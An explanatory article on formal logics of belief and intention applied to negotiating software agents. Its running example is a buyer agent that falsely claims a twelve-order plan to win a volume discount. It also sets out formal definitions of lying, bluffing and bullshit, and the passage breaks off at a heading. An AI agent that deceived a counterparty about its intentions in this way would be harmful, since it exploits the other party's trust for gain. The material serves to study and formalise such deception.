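# How Negotiating Software Agents Can Mislead Each Other About What They Intend

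## What does it mean for a negotiating agent to misrepresent its intentions?

An agent misrepresents its intentions when it deliberately tries to make another agent believe it has an intention it does not have. For example, a shopper might hint at a second purchase to get a discount on the first, with no plan to make the second. Computer scientists study the same behavior in programs that bargain for owners with differing interests. They borrow the idea of opportunism from economics and use a logic from philosophy to express what an agent believes about another agent's plans.

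A software agent, in this literature, is a program that selects its own actions to pursue a goal, and several agents in one environment form a multi-agent system. In *Negotiation and Joint Commitments in Multi-Agent Systems* (about 2001), Panzarasa and Jennings describe negotiation as starting from a joint commitment to an end, which means that the agents all intend it, each is committed to the group to bring it about, and they mutually believe this. If negotiation succeeds, it turns that commitment into a joint commitment to a means. In a sale, the buyer and seller both want the goods to go one way and the payment the other, but they have to settle the plan, including the price, time, place, quality and guarantees. A plan in this model is an action that a particular group has to perform, that will take place before a certain date, and that will bring about the desired state once done.

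The two most important attitudes here are belief and intention. A belief is something an agent takes to be true, though it may be false. Bel(i, p) means that agent i believes p. An intention is a state of affairs or plan that an agent has committed itself to bringing about. Int(i, p) means that agent i intends p. Panzarasa and Jennings attach a time to every formula, so an agent can hold an intention in January and lack it in March.

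Saying that a program believes, desires or intends something need not imply that it has an inner life. In *Formal Methods in DAI* (distributed artificial intelligence), Singh, Rao and Georgeff treat such terms as high-level specifications, which describe an agent's state and likely behaviour regardless of how it was built. To show why one attitude is not enough, they give the example of an agent that desires to win the lottery and intends to buy a ticket, but does not believe that it will ever win. They also point out that an agent can persist with an intention and still fail, since intending to do something does not entail knowing how to do it.

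### The buyer and the supplier

Suppose a buyer agent negotiates with a supplier agent over a component, with one unit per order. The supplier charges 100 for a single order, but offers a volume price of 80 per order to customers who order every month for a year. It spends 70 to make each unit and 20 once to set up production for a new customer. The buyer says it plans to place twelve monthly orders and gets the price of 80. It actually plans to order once, and nothing in the agreement obliges it to order again.

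| What the buyer orders | The supplier's sum | The supplier earns |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve orders at 80 | 12 × (80 − 70) − 20 | 100 |
| One order at 100 | (100 − 70) − 20 | 10 |
| One order at 80 | (80 − 70) − 20 | −10 |

Compared with an honest single order, the false plan saves the buyer 20 and leaves the supplier 20 worse off. The supplier would need two orders at 80 to recover its set-up cost, and a third to earn what one order at 100 would have brought. The discount is therefore worth giving only if the buyer places later orders, and when the two agents settle the price, the only evidence that it will is what it says about its plans.

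### False plans, false facts and false price limits

*Towards a Framework for Predicting Opportunism in Multi-agent Systems* (Luo, Meyer and Knobbout, 2017) opens with the example of a seller that sells a cup it knows to be broken to a buyer that does not know. The seller conceals a fact that already exists at the moment of sale, and the buyer could find the damage by looking closely enough. A supplier that is told "I will order every month" has no object to examine, because the statement concerns what the speaker is now committed to doing later.

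Business cases include false statements of intention, false statements of fact, and sometimes a mixture. *Opportunism in Interfirm Relationships* (Wathne and Heide, 2000) lists suppliers who advertise an alluring offer for a product they do not intend to sell, which misrepresents only their intention. It also recounts the allegation that José Ignacio López de Arriortua, then head of purchasing at General Motors, exaggerated rival bids to push suppliers' prices lower. That would be a false statement of fact, because somebody could check it against the actual bid documents.

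Wathne and Heide's example of Lear Corporation is harder to classify. Ford gave Lear the whole job of designing and making the seats for the 1996 Taurus. According to the magazine report they retell, Lear was badly short of engineers and committed itself to a contract it knew it could not fulfil. Wathne and Heide class this as withholding information, and Lear did hide the shortage. But a firm can hardly intend to deliver what it knows it cannot, so Lear's promise also misrepresented its intentions.

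An agent's preferences also differ from its intentions. A preference is a ranking of outcomes, and an agent may intend a plan that it ranks below another. Panzarasa and Jennings deliberately leave intentions and preferences unconnected in their axioms, because agents who compromise end up intending a plan that is not their favourite. The buyer might therefore truthfully say that it would most like a year of monthly deliveries, yet intend to order only once because its budget allows no more. If it also said that it planned to order every month, it would be misrepresenting its plan even though it had reported its preference truthfully.

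A price limit is the worst price at which an agent would still trade, and bargainers often misstate it. In the example, though, the buyer saves less by lying about its limit than by lying about its plan. If the buyer admits that it wants one unit but claims that it cannot pay more than 80, a supplier that knows its own costs will refuse, because it would lose 10 on the sale. The lowest price the supplier could accept for a single order without losing money is 90, so lying about the limit could save the buyer at most 10. Lying about the plan saves 20, because it changes what the supplier thinks it is selling.

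A misstated intention is also much harder to prove than a misstated fact. The buyer can see that the cup is broken once it is home, though the seller must also have known. Eleven missing orders do not show what the buyer intended when it spoke. Hodgson (2004), in *Opportunism is not the only reason why firms exist*, traces an instruction from the mind of one person to the act of another and finds four transitions at which its content can shift, only one of which can involve deceit. In his example, an American boss who wanted a document put on the notice board told a British assistant to "post" it, and the assistant prepared to mail it to the addressee. Such misunderstandings, or failures of foresight, can wreck an agreement between two honest parties, so the test of misrepresentation has to be what the agent intended when it made the statement.

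### Opportunism

Economists call the buyer's conduct opportunism, which means exploiting another party's lack of information or foresight for one's own gain and at that party's expense. The economist Oliver Williamson brought the term into the theory of the firm in 1975 and defined it as "self-interest seeking with guile". Guile separates it from ordinary self-interest. A buyer that haggles hard or takes a discount the supplier offers to everybody is also pursuing its own interest, but the buyer in the example does so by creating a false belief. In 1985 Williamson explained that opportunism includes lying, stealing and cheating, as well as subtler efforts to mislead or confuse.

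According to *Oliver Williamson's Opportunism* (Todorova, 2026), Williamson borrowed the word "opportunism" from political science and from Machiavelli, who advised rulers to break a promise when keeping it would harm them and their reasons for making it had gone. Williamson's definition covers both Machiavelli's ruler, who may well have meant the promise when he made it, and the buyer, who never did.

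Williamson contrasted opportunism with what he called stewardship, in which people always keep their promises, so a promise is as good as a contract (Organizations and Markets, *Does Transaction Cost Economics Need Opportunism?*, 2006). Among stewards, the supplier could give the volume price on the buyer's word alone. Williamson argued in *Opportunism and its Critics* (1993) that gaps in a contract would do no harm among stewards, because the parties would promise to disclose everything and cooperate, and would then do it. When people don't always keep their promises, such promises are easy to make and do not enforce themselves. He thought that an honest majority needs safeguards against a determined minority, not that most people cheat most of the time.

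Not every economist found the concept of opportunism necessary. Organizations and Markets names several later theories of the firm that rely on ordinary self-interest and never mention opportunism. Hodgson accepts that opportunism exists but denies that it alone explains why firms exist. Both objections are about how to explain firms, so they don't remove the need for a word for deliberate deceit in bargaining.

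Economists also distinguish opportunism before an agreement from opportunism after it. Panzarasa and Jennings use the standard terms, calling it adverse selection when an agent exploits private information before the deal and moral hazard when it misbehaves afterwards because the other side cannot foresee or observe everything. The buyer misleads before the deal, and the private information it exploits is its own plan.

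### Possible worlds and the axioms

To state this exactly, logicians describe an agent's attitudes using possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) introduces the method with a woman, Zoe, who cannot see her yard. The yard may or may not contain a hen, and it may or may not contain a dog, which makes four worlds. The hen always clucks and the dog never barks. In fact there is a hen and no dog. Zoe hears the hen, which leaves two worlds she cannot tell apart, one with a dog and one without. She knows there is a hen, because that is true in both, but she does not know whether there is a dog.

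One can picture an accessibility relation as a set of arrows between possible worlds. Each attitude, such as belief or intention, has its own set. A belief arrow from world x to world y means that an agent in x takes y to be possible, and the agent believes p if p is true in every world its belief arrows reach. Intention arrows lead to the worlds that fit what the agent has committed itself to, and the agent intends p if p is true in all of those worlds.

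The example needs only two worlds. In W1 the buyer orders twelve times, and in W2, the real world, it orders once. The supplier believed what the buyer said, so its only belief arrow from each world leads to W1. In W2, therefore, W1 is the only world the supplier considers possible, and it mistakenly believes that twelve orders will come.

We can now add the buyer's intention arrows, with one from each world back to itself. The buyer intends twelve orders in W1 and one in W2. In W2, the supplier considers only W1 possible, where the buyer intends twelve. So Bel(supplier, Int(buyer, twelve orders)) is true in W2, although Int(buyer, twelve orders) is false there. An attitude about an attitude, such as this belief about an intention, is called a nested attitude.

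Conditions on the arrows correspond to axioms, general principles that hold for every p and q. The letters are traditional.

| Axiom | In words | Condition on the arrows | Holds for |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | An agent that believes p, and believes that p implies q, believes q | None | Belief, knowledge, intention |
| D | An agent that believes p does not also believe not-p | At least one arrow leaves every world | Belief, knowledge, intention |
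| T | What an agent knows is true | Every world has an arrow to itself | Knowledge |
| 4 | An agent that believes p believes that it believes p | If arrows lead from x to y and from y to z, one leads from x to z | Belief, knowledge |
| 5 | An agent that does not believe p believes that it does not | If arrows lead from x to y and from x to z, one leads from y to z | Belief, knowledge |

For the other attitudes, "believes" in the last column should be replaced by "knows" or "intends". The traditional logic of belief is KD45, named for its axioms, and the traditional logic of knowledge is S5, which also has axiom T (Baltag and Renne, 2016, *Supplement to Dynamic Epistemic Logic*). Panzarasa and Jennings adopt KD45 for belief and give intention only K and D.

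Only T separates knowledge from false belief. The supplier's arrows satisfy every condition for belief, yet W2 has no belief arrow to itself, so the supplier has ruled out the world it is actually in. Knowledge also requires T, which gives W2 an arrow to itself, so the supplier has to consider W2. Twelve orders do not arrive in W2, so the supplier does not know that they will. Nobody can know something false, because what an agent knows must be true in every world it considers, and under T the real world is always one of them.

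Ordering exactly once and ordering twelve times exclude each other, so under K and D, a buyer that intends the first cannot also intend the second. It therefore cannot excuse its announcement by claiming to have intended both, and the announcement is false. Panzarasa and Jennings add a further constraint, weak realism, under which an agent's intentions do not contradict its beliefs. The verdict on Lear given above follows from this constraint, provided that Lear really believed it would not deliver.

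K is the least realistic of the axioms. It makes agents believe every logical consequence of their beliefs, a problem known as logical omniscience, whereas real reasoners often miss consequences. This fits poorly with Panzarasa and Jennings's stated aim of modelling agents with limited rationality. In their logic, agents can hold mistaken or outdated beliefs but never fail to draw a conclusion, so the supplier is wrong about the buyer but makes no errors in its calculations. Applied to intention, K has the stranger result that agents intend everything that necessarily follows from what they intend. If costs are the same in every world, a single order at 80 always means a loss of 10 for the supplier, so a buyer that intends the order also intends the loss, even if it cares only about the discount. Singh, Rao and Georgeff regard such consequences as an undesirable feature of the modal approach.

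Axioms 4 and 5, which concern introspection, give an agent complete access to its own beliefs but none to any other agent's mind. Singh, Rao and Georgeff consider 5 a particularly strong assumption. The supplier can know that it believes the buyer will place the twelve orders, yet be unable to tell whether the buyer intends to.

The buyer intends the supplier to believe that the buyer intends to place twelve orders. This adds one more layer of nesting, written Int(buyer, Bel(supplier, Int(buyer, twelve orders))). Panzarasa and Jennings state in their Property 4 that an agent can have an intention of this form without having the innermost intention.

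## How does a logic of belief and intention express the deception?

Panzarasa and Jennings express the deception as a failed inference, in which an agent's intention that others believe it has a plan does not imply that it has the plan. The paper appeared in the proceedings of a 2001 workshop on artificial societies. Lindemann, Jonker and Castelfranchi (2001), in their *Preface* to that volume, note that the paper's assumptions abstract from specific negotiation strategies and identify the processes that underlie negotiation in general. The model therefore represents agents' beliefs, intentions, preferences and obligations to each other, but not bidding rules or tactics.

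On this view, agents negotiate because they do not know whether they share a plan. Even two agents that favour the same plan from the start would have to talk to find that out. The outcome depends on what each comes to believe about the other's intentions, and a deceiver tries to influence those beliefs.

### From a shared goal to a shared plan

Two agents can intend the same thing without intending it together. In *Formalizing Collaborative Decision-making and Practical Reasoning in Multi-agent Systems*, a longer account of the logic, Panzarasa, Jennings and Norman (2002) give the example of two scientists who each intend to find the cause of a disease. They may be rivals who each hope the other gives up. A joint intention therefore requires that each member intends the goal and intends the others to intend it, and that the members mutually believe both things.

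Even a joint intention is fragile, because a member could drop it and leave without breaking any obligation. A joint commitment adds three conditions:

- The members mutually believe that the goal will come about.
- Each member has a social commitment, an obligation to the group to help bring the goal about, and the members mutually believe this.
- The joint intention will last until they mutually believe either that the goal will fail or that some member has dropped its commitment. They mutually believe this condition too.

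Panzarasa and Jennings describe how negotiation turns a group's joint commitment to a goal into a joint commitment to a plan. They base this description on six assumptions about how members of such a group behave.

| Assumption | Content |
|---|---|
| 1 | The group keeps its commitment to the goal if, and only if, at least one member comes to believe in a plan for reaching it. |
| 2 | A member that believes in a feasible plan either believes it is the only one or has a favourite among the feasible plans. |
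| 3 | A member that believes a plan is the only one intends that plan. |
| 4 | Until the group agrees on a plan, a member with a favourite intends its favourite. |
| 5 | A member that intends a plan also intends every member to believe that it does. |
| 6 | If all members intend the same plan, they become jointly committed to it. |

Suppose the buyer and the supplier share the goal of a sale. The supplier is considering two plans, twelve monthly orders at 80 or a single order at 100, and prefers the first. By Assumption 4, it intends the twelve orders. By Assumption 5, it also intends the buyer to believe that it intends them, so in practice it makes an offer. If the buyer also came to intend the twelve orders, the two intentions would become a joint commitment by Assumption 6.

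Assumption 4 stops applying once agents reach an agreement, because they compromise. Under Property 2 of the model, a group can be jointly committed to a plan even if a member prefers another. That member intended its preferred plan before the agreement and intends the agreed plan afterwards, so it must have dropped the first intention. A buyer that argues for a single order and later accepts twelve has therefore not misled anybody, provided it had each intention when it announced it.

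### A countermodel for Property 4

Let i be the buyer and j the supplier. Let p mean that the two of them carry out the twelve-order plan, and q that they carry out a plan of exactly one order. Apart from the time stamps and the condition that both are jointly committed to the goal, Property 4 concerns the step from

Int(i, Bel(j, Int(i, p))) to Int(i, p).

Property 4 is that this step is a non-theorem, meaning that the axioms do not prove it. Text copies of the paper drop the sign that marks the formula as a non-theorem, so it looks like a law that agents only ever pretend to have plans they really have, which is the opposite of what Panzarasa and Jennings claim. They explain that the step fails because the agent might intend some other plan. They add that it also fails when the innermost intention belongs to a third agent. For instance, a buyer could intend the supplier to believe that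 a rival supplier plans to cut its prices, when the rival has no such plan.

They argue for Property 4 in words but give no countermodel, that is, a set of possible worlds that satisfies the axioms and makes the formula false. The following four worlds, which are not from their paper, form one.

| World | Plan carried out | Buyer's belief and intention arrows | Supplier's belief arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
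| w0 | One order (q) | To w1 | To w2 |
| w1 | One order (q) | To w1 | To w2 |
| w2 | Twelve orders (p) | To w3 | To w2 |
| w3 | Twelve orders (p) | To w3 | To w3 |

In the real world, w0, the buyer aims for w1. The supplier believes it is in w2, where the buyer aims for w3.

Evaluating a nested formula starts with its innermost part. In w2 and w3 the buyer intends p, because its intention arrows from those worlds lead to w3, where p is true. In w0 and w1 it does not intend p, because its intention arrows from those worlds lead to w1, where p is false. The supplier's belief arrows all end in w2 or w3, so in every world the supplier believes that the buyer intends p. This includes w1, the only world the buyer's intention arrow reaches from w0, so in w0 the buyer intends the supplier to believe that the buyer intends p. But in w0 the buyer intends q, not p, so the supplier is deceived.

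The model also has to satisfy the axioms. K holds whatever the arrows are. D holds because every world has an arrow of each kind. 4 and 5 hold because each belief arrow ends in a world whose belief arrow leads back to itself. Weak realism requires an intention arrow and a belief arrow to reach the same world. The buyer's arrows meet this requirement because the two kinds coincide, and the supplier's can be made to coincide too.

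The remaining condition is joint commitment to the goal. The goal is true in all four worlds, so both agents believe it, intend it and intend each other to intend it, and they mutually believe all this. If each also has a social commitment to the goal in every world, and nothing changes over time, the two are jointly committed to it in w0. Every condition of Property 4 then holds, but its conclusion is false.

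Two worlds would have been enough to show how the supplier's belief could be false. Merging w0 with w1 and w2 with w3 gives the two-world picture used earlier for that purpose. Keeping w0 and w1 separate lets the model also represent a failed attempt to deceive. If the supplier's arrows from w0 lead back to w0, the supplier sees through the buyer. The buyer still intends to be believed, because the supplier believes it in w1, the world the buyer aims for.

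### If the supplier has to know

In the prose around Assumption 5, Panzarasa and Jennings write that an agent intends the others to know about its plan, but their formula uses belief, which implies less. Suppose the buyer intends the supplier to know that the buyer intends p, written Int(i, Know(j, Int(i, p))). Then the supplier knows this in every world the buyer aims for. By axiom T, whatever an agent knows is true, so the buyer does intend p in all those worlds. The buyer therefore intends to intend p, written Int(i, Int(i, p)). Belief has no axiom T, so this conclusion does not follow if the buyer only intends the supplier to believe that the buyer intends p.

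An agent can still intend to intend p without intending p. Suppose there are three worlds, a, b and c, and p is true only in c. The buyer's intention arrows lead from a to b, from b to c and from c to itself. Its belief arrows lead from every world to both b and c. The supplier knows everything, so each of its knowledge arrows leads from a world to itself. In b the buyer intends p and the supplier knows it, so in a the buyer intends the supplier to know that it intends p. But p is false in b, so in a the buyer does not intend p.

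The buyer in a is also wrong about its own intentions. It believes that it intends p, because that is true in both b and c. An extra axiom would rule out this mistake by requiring an agent that does not intend p to believe that it does not. With this axiom and weak realism, a buyer that intends to intend p must also intend p. By weak realism, it does not believe that it lacks the intention. If it did lack the intention, then by the new axiom it would believe that it did.

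This is an addition to the logic, because Panzarasa and colleagues' axioms for intention do not require an agent to be right about what it intends. One could also add the principle that an agent that intends to intend p also intends p, but that amounts to assuming the result.

With either addition, an agent that aims to make its plan known must have the plan, but one that aims only to be believed need not have it, even with the introspection axiom. The four-world model already satisfies that axiom, because the buyer in w0 considers only w1 possible and has the same intentions in both worlds.

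### What the formula leaves out

Misrepresentation is deliberate, so the buyer must be aware that it lacks the plan it wants the supplier to believe it has. The formulas for Property 4 do not require this awareness. The confused buyer in world a does not intend p but thinks that it does, and it wants the supplier to believe that it intends p. Excluding such a buyer requires adding either the introspection axiom or the condition that the buyer believes it does not intend p.

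The formulas also treat an undecided buyer like one with a contrary plan, since neither intends p. Adding two intention arrows for the buyer to the four-world model, from w0 to w3 and from w1 to w3, makes the buyer undecided. In w0 its intentions now allow both one order and twelve, so it intends neither plan, though it still intends the supplier to believe that it has settled on twelve. But the supplier is more likely to get its later orders from this buyer than from one that has decided to stop.

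Property 4 also does not include a message, although Panzarasa and Jennings expect an agent to influence others by sending one in most cases. A buyer that has sent nothing can satisfy the formula, and so can one that leaves a false sales forecast where the supplier will find it. Panzarasa and colleagues likewise describe communication by its effects, without modelling the means. Their longer logic does have an operator for an attempt, in which an agent performs an action to bring about one state or, failing that, a lesser one. This operator could at least express that the buyer did something to mislead the supplier.

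The buyer can intend to deceive the supplier and fail. Weak realism requires only that the buyer does not believe that the supplier will not believe it. A buyer that is certain the supplier has seen through its plan therefore cannot intend to deceive the supplier about that plan. Because the logic has no probabilities, a buyer can still have the intention when it strongly doubts that it will succeed.

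Finally, the formula omits both the benefit to the deceiver and the harm to the other agent. Panzarasa and Jennings call the behaviour opportunistic and explain that a mistaken belief may lead the other agent to act in a way that benefits the deceiver. Yet their formula would apply equally to a buyer that invented a plan to spare the supplier disappointment and paid more as a result. They could use their preference operator to add that the buyer prefers the deal it gets by being believed, but a ranking cannot express that the false plan saves the buyer 20.

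### The conflict with the disclosure assumption

The countermodel shows that the axioms do not prove the step from pretending to intending. However, it violates Assumption 5, the disclosure assumption. In w0 the buyer intends one order, so Assumption 5 requires it to intend that the supplier believe that it intends this order, but in w1 the supplier believes something else. No other countermodel would satisfy the assumption either, as long as the real and pretended plans exclude each other. The following derivation uses only the paper's axioms and Assumption 5, but it does not appear in the paper.

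| Step | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Int(i, q) | The buyer's real plan |
| 2 | Int(i, Bel(j, Int(i, p))) | The buyer pretends to intend p |
| 3 | Int(i, Bel(j, Int(i, q))) | Step 1 and Assumption 5 |
| 4 | Int(i, Bel(j, Int(i, p and q))) | Steps 2 and 3, with K for belief and intention |
| 5 | Not Int(i, Bel(j, Int(i, p and q))) | p and q exclude each other, with D for belief and intention |

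Steps 4 and 5 contradict each other. Step 4 follows from K, which lets an agent's intentions combine with one another, and likewise its beliefs. The buyer therefore intends the supplier to believe that the buyer intends both plans together. Step 5 follows from D and the rule of necessitation, by which agents believe and intend everything the logic proves. Since no world contains both p and q, nobody can intend both. The supplier believes this, so it cannot believe that the buyer intends both. The buyer, in turn, cannot intend the supplier to believe it.

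The derivation needs no introspection axiom, but it does depend on agents being perfect logicians. A real supplier might believe there are twelve orders when it plans production and only one when it assesses credit, and never compare the two beliefs. K makes this impossible, so the contradiction arises partly because the logic gives every agent unrealistic reasoning powers.

Assumption 5 only applies to an agent that intends some plan, and Assumptions 2 to 4 ensure that most negotiators do. If the buyer believes that some plan is feasible, then by Assumption 2 it either considers that plan the only one or has a favourite. By Assumptions 3 and 4, it then intends the only plan or the favourite, so it cannot remain undecided before an agreement. If all the available plans also exclude one another, the plan it pretends to have must be the one it really has. For such a buyer, the assumptions prove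 the inference that, according to Property 4, the axioms do not prove.

The formal definition of a plan complicates this slightly because it requires that the action will occur, whereas the prose version of Assumption 1 describes a plan that the group "might perform". Under the formal definition, an agent that believes in two mutually exclusive plans believes that both will happen, which violates D. An agent that believes in a plan also believes that both the plan and the goal will come true, so it believes that the goal will come true if and only if the group performs the plan. Panzarasa and Jennings use this same biconditional to express the judgement that a plan is the only one. By Assumption 3, the agent then intends every plan it believes in, before comparing any alternatives. Their account of choice needs a weaker notion of a plan, as something the group could do.

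Two kinds of pretence remain possible even when Assumption 5 fully holds. In one, a buyer may expect to get the component somehow without believing in any particular plan. It then has nothing to disclose, so it can pretend to intend twelve orders, provided the supplier has a plan in mind and so maintains the shared commitment under Assumption 1.

A buyer may also pretend to intend something on top of its real plan. Suppose the buyer intends a first delivery that both agents have agreed on, and openly says so, but then pretends to intend eleven more. The two intentions are compatible, so the supplier can believe in both without contradiction. A model with two worlds, one with only the first delivery and one with all twelve, can satisfy all six assumptions. The buyer's arrows lead from each world to itself, and the supplier's always lead to the world with twelve deliveries.

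Whether the contradiction follows then depends on how one describes the buyer's plan. It follows if the plan is "one order and no more", but not if the plan is "a first order" and the buyer has no plan for the rest. Either description could probably fit a commercial liar, so it would be odd if the wording determined whether its lie was possible.

A better solution is to read disclosure as a default, a rule that holds unless there is a reason for an exception. The paper's wording supports this reading. Panzarasa and Jennings introduce Assumption 5 with "we expect", and their discussion of opportunism describes an agent that intends to hide its strategy from another. Such an agent has a plan and does not intend the other to know of it, which Assumption 5 would rule out if it had no exceptions. They trace opportunism to diverging interests, so a natural exception would be an agent that stands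 to lose by being open.

This change would lose little. Properties 1 to 4 come from the definition of joint commitment and from what the axioms leave unprovable, and none of them relies on Assumption 5. The main use of Assumption 5 is in the account of how negotiation proceeds, where an agent that rejects a proposal announces the plan it prefers as a counter-proposal. That account would still describe agents with no reason to conceal anything.

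In the longer version of the logic, Panzarasa and colleagues used a weaker form of the assumption. As long as the group keeps its commitment and the member keeps its intention, the member will eventually try to make its plan a matter of mutual belief. Failing that, it will at least try to make known that it considers the plan satisfactory or the only one available. This allows a deception that ends before the attempt begins. In January, the buyer could pretend to intend twelve orders, then reveal its real plan in March after receiving the discount. It still could not conceal its plan the whole time that both the plan and the shared commitment lasted.

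### An agreement that only one side has

If the deception succeeds, the supplier believes that the two have agreed on twelve orders, but in this model they have not. Under Property 1, when a group is jointly committed to a goal and to a plan for reaching it, every member intends both. The buyer does not intend the twelve-order plan, so there is no joint commitment to it. Assumption 6 cannot create one either, because it requires all members to have the intention, and a pretended intention does not count.

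The supplier can nevertheless believe that there is a joint commitment. In the four-world model, it believes it is in w2, where both agents intend the twelve orders, each intends the other to intend them, and they mutually believe this. If both also have the necessary social commitments in w2 and w3, the joint commitment exists in w2, so in w0 the supplier believes there is one. Even in w0, the supplier does intend the twelve orders, and it sets up production and charges 80 as its part of a plan that only it intends.

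The joint commitment fails because the buyer lacks the intention. Showing this requires no introspection axiom, but showing that the mutual belief is also missing does. Without the axiom, the buyer could wrongly believe that it intends the twelve orders, and both agents could then believe it, believe that both believe it, and so on. With the axiom, the buyer believes that it does not intend them, so the mutual belief fails at the first level and the buyer can work out that there is no joint commitment.

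The joint commitment to the goal can survive the deception, because both agents want the component and the payment to change hands. Panzarasa and Jennings regard that earlier commitment as a kind of agreement to reach an agreement. It cannot specify everything the agents may do while they negotiate, and the buyer exploits what it leaves open.

An agreement in this sense is a state of mind that the agents share, so it is narrower than a signed contract. Panzarasa and Jennings acknowledge that a group may also settle on a plan by majority vote or appeal to authority, without every member intending it, but they leave these procedures aside. Panzarasa and colleagues also separate obligation from intention, treating social commitment as a basic notion that is not defined by what an agent intends. If the buyer had signed for twelve orders, it could be obliged to the supplier to place them without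 intending to do so.

Oddly, the definition of joint commitment implies that even a buyer that was sincere in January may never have been part of one. Suppose the buyer intended twelve orders in January and secretly gave up the plan in March. A joint commitment requires the joint intention to last until the members mutually believe that the goal will fail or that one of them has dropped its commitment. The buyer's secret change of mind ends the joint intention before there is any such mutual belief, so there was no joint commitment in January either. The supplier has no agreement with either this buyer or one that lied from the start, and the only difference between the two buyers is whether Int(i, p) was true in January.

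## How do formal accounts tell a lie about intentions from a bluff, silence or a change of mind?

A lie requires a statement and a speaker that believes it is false. Property 4 includes neither, so it does not distinguish a buyer that lies about its plan from one that stays silent or is confused. *A Formal Account of Dishonesty* (Sakama, Caminada and Herzig, 2014) supplies both. Its logic has operators for belief and intention and adds one for communication. Com(i, j, s) means that agent i communicates the sentence s to agent j, in words or otherwise.

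Belief again obeys KD45, while intention and communication obey K and D. A buyer that announces twelve orders therefore also announces more than one, and nobody can communicate a contradiction. Sakama and colleagues use these operators to define the following acts.

| Act | What i communicates | What i believes | What i intends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere statement | i communicates s | s is true | No condition |
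| Lie | i communicates s | s is false | j believes s |
| Bullshit | i communicates s | Neither that s is true nor that it is false | No condition |
| Withholding information | i does not communicate s | s is true | j does not believe s |
| Half-truth | i communicates s, but not that r is false | s is true and r is false | j believes both s and r |

A half-truth further requires that i believes that j takes s to imply r, and that i does not believe that j already believes r. Sincere statements and bullshit also have "intentional" versions, in which i intends j to believe s.

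The definition of lying comes from the philosopher James Mahon and does not require the statement to be false. A seller that believes a cup is broken and calls it sound is lying even if the cup turns out to be sound. "Bullshit" is Harry Frankfurt's term for what someone says without caring whether it is true, as when a consultant advises a client to buy shares with no idea whether they are a good investment.

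None of these acts depends on whether the hearer is convinced. If a buyer lies and the supplier sees through the lie, the buyer has not deceived anybody, because deception requires the act to cause a false belief. In *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, Heidenreich (2016) compared several formal definitions with conditions drawn from philosophy. A lie needs a statement, an addressee, a speaker that believes the statement false and an intent to deceive, but it need not succeed. He judged an earlier version by Sakama and colleagues, which has the same formula for lying, the most comprehensive of the definitions he reviewed.

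### The buyer's lie

As before, i is the buyer, j is the supplier, and p means that they carry out the twelve-order plan. Putting "the buyer intends p" in place of s turns the definition of a lie into three conditions:

- Com(i, j, Int(i, p)): the buyer tells the supplier that it intends the twelve orders.
- Bel(i, not Int(i, p)): the buyer believes that it does not intend them.
- Int(i, Bel(j, Int(i, p))): the buyer intends the supplier to believe that it does.

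The last condition is the premise of Property 4. The other conditions add the missing message and exclude the buyer that is confused about its own plan.

Sakama and colleagues also define lying with an objective, where the speaker wants the hearer to reach some further conclusion. Here the buyer could intend the supplier to conclude that a price of 80 will be profitable. The buyer does not think the supplier already believes this, but it does think the supplier believes a twelve-order plan would make the price profitable. The buyer then claims to have such a plan while believing that it has none.

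Under this definition, the buyer does not have to intend the supplier to believe the claim itself. In one of their examples, a woman ends a sales call by falsely saying that she has something on the stove. She wants the caller to conclude that she cannot talk, and may not care whether he thinks she is cooking. The objective is still only a belief, so the logic cannot express that the buyer saves 20.

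Their second definition of lying covers a speaker who cannot expect the hearer to believe the statement. For example, a crime boss who has discovered that one of his men is an undercover FBI agent tells him there are no informants in the organisation. The boss can't intend the agent to believe this, only to believe that the boss believes it. The definition therefore replaces the intention that the hearer j believe s with the intention that j believe that the speaker i believes s.

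### Why a false statement of intention cannot be an honest mistake

Sakama and colleagues include two introspection axioms that make agents right about their own intentions. An agent that intends p believes that it does, and an agent that does not intend p believes that it does not. Panzarasa and Jennings's logic lacks the second axiom.

Suppose the buyer says it intends the twelve orders when it does not. By introspection, it believes that it does not intend them, so by D it cannot also believe that it does. A sincere speaker believes what it communicates, so the buyer's statement is not sincere.

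This argument does not work for facts. A buyer that says the component fits its machine may believe this and be wrong, because belief has no axiom T and no other axiom makes the buyer right about its machine. The supplier can also be honestly wrong about what the buyer intends.

The same axioms have further consequences for intentions that Sakama and colleagues do not draw. A liar can accidentally say something true about facts, as the seller of the sound cup did, but not about its own intentions. If the buyer had the plan, it would believe that it did, so when it believes that it lacks the plan, it is right.

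An agent also cannot bullshit about its own intentions, because it always has a belief about whether it has them. Sakama and colleagues prove the same about an agent's own beliefs. They also prove that a speaker who communicates something, intending the hearer to believe it, is either sincere, lying or bullshitting. Such a speaker, when talking about its own intentions, must therefore be either sincere or lying, depending on whether the statement is true.

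Even the two definitions of lying coincide for lies about the speaker's own intentions. In this logic, an agent intends p exactly when it believes that it intends p, and every agent believes this equivalence. So if the buyer intends the supplier to believe that the buyer thinks it has the plan, the buyer also intends the supplier to believe that the buyer has the plan. Heidenreich criticises a 2003 definition by Barry O'Neill for requiring only an intention about the speaker's apparent belief, but with these axioms the criticism does not affect such lies.

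The strength of these results depends on the introspection axioms. A buyer might use one program to plan purchases and another to write messages. If the message program reads an outdated plan, the buyer as a whole makes a false statement of intention without any attempt to deceive. Its designer could prevent this by making the message program check the current plan first. The example also departs slightly from the definitions, because Sakama and colleagues mean an intention to act now, whereas the buyer announces a plan for the coming year.

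### Bluffs

The logician van Ditmarsch uses "bluff" for something close to what Sakama and colleagues call bullshit. In that sense, the buyer can bluff about what it will do, but not about its current plan. "We will order every month" is a prediction, so the buyer is communicating p instead of Int(i, p). A buyer that has not settled on a plan may have no belief about whether p will come true, in which case it is bullshitting when it says this. If it says "we plan to order every month" and intends the supplier to believe this, it is lying, because it knows it has no such plan.

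A small change of wording therefore turns bullshit into a lie, although the supplier might interpret both sentences the same way. If the buyer also expects the supplier to infer a settled plan from the prediction, it intends the supplier to form the same false belief in both cases.

In bargaining, "bluff" more often means an empty threat. Suppose the buyer says it will leave if the supplier refuses a price of 80, when it would really stay and pay 100. This threat can count as sincere in the logic, even though it seems to be a lie about a conditional plan. The logic uses an ordinary "if ... then", which is true whenever the "if" part is false. The buyer intends the supplier to accept, so the supplier accepts in every world the buyer aims for. "If the supplier refuses, the buyer leaves" is therefore true in all those worlds, so the buyer counts as intending it.

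A logic can treat the threat as a lie only if it has a conditional for what the buyer would do if the supplier refused, even though the buyer is not aiming for a refusal. Sakama and colleagues' logic has no such conditional.

### Silence and half-truths

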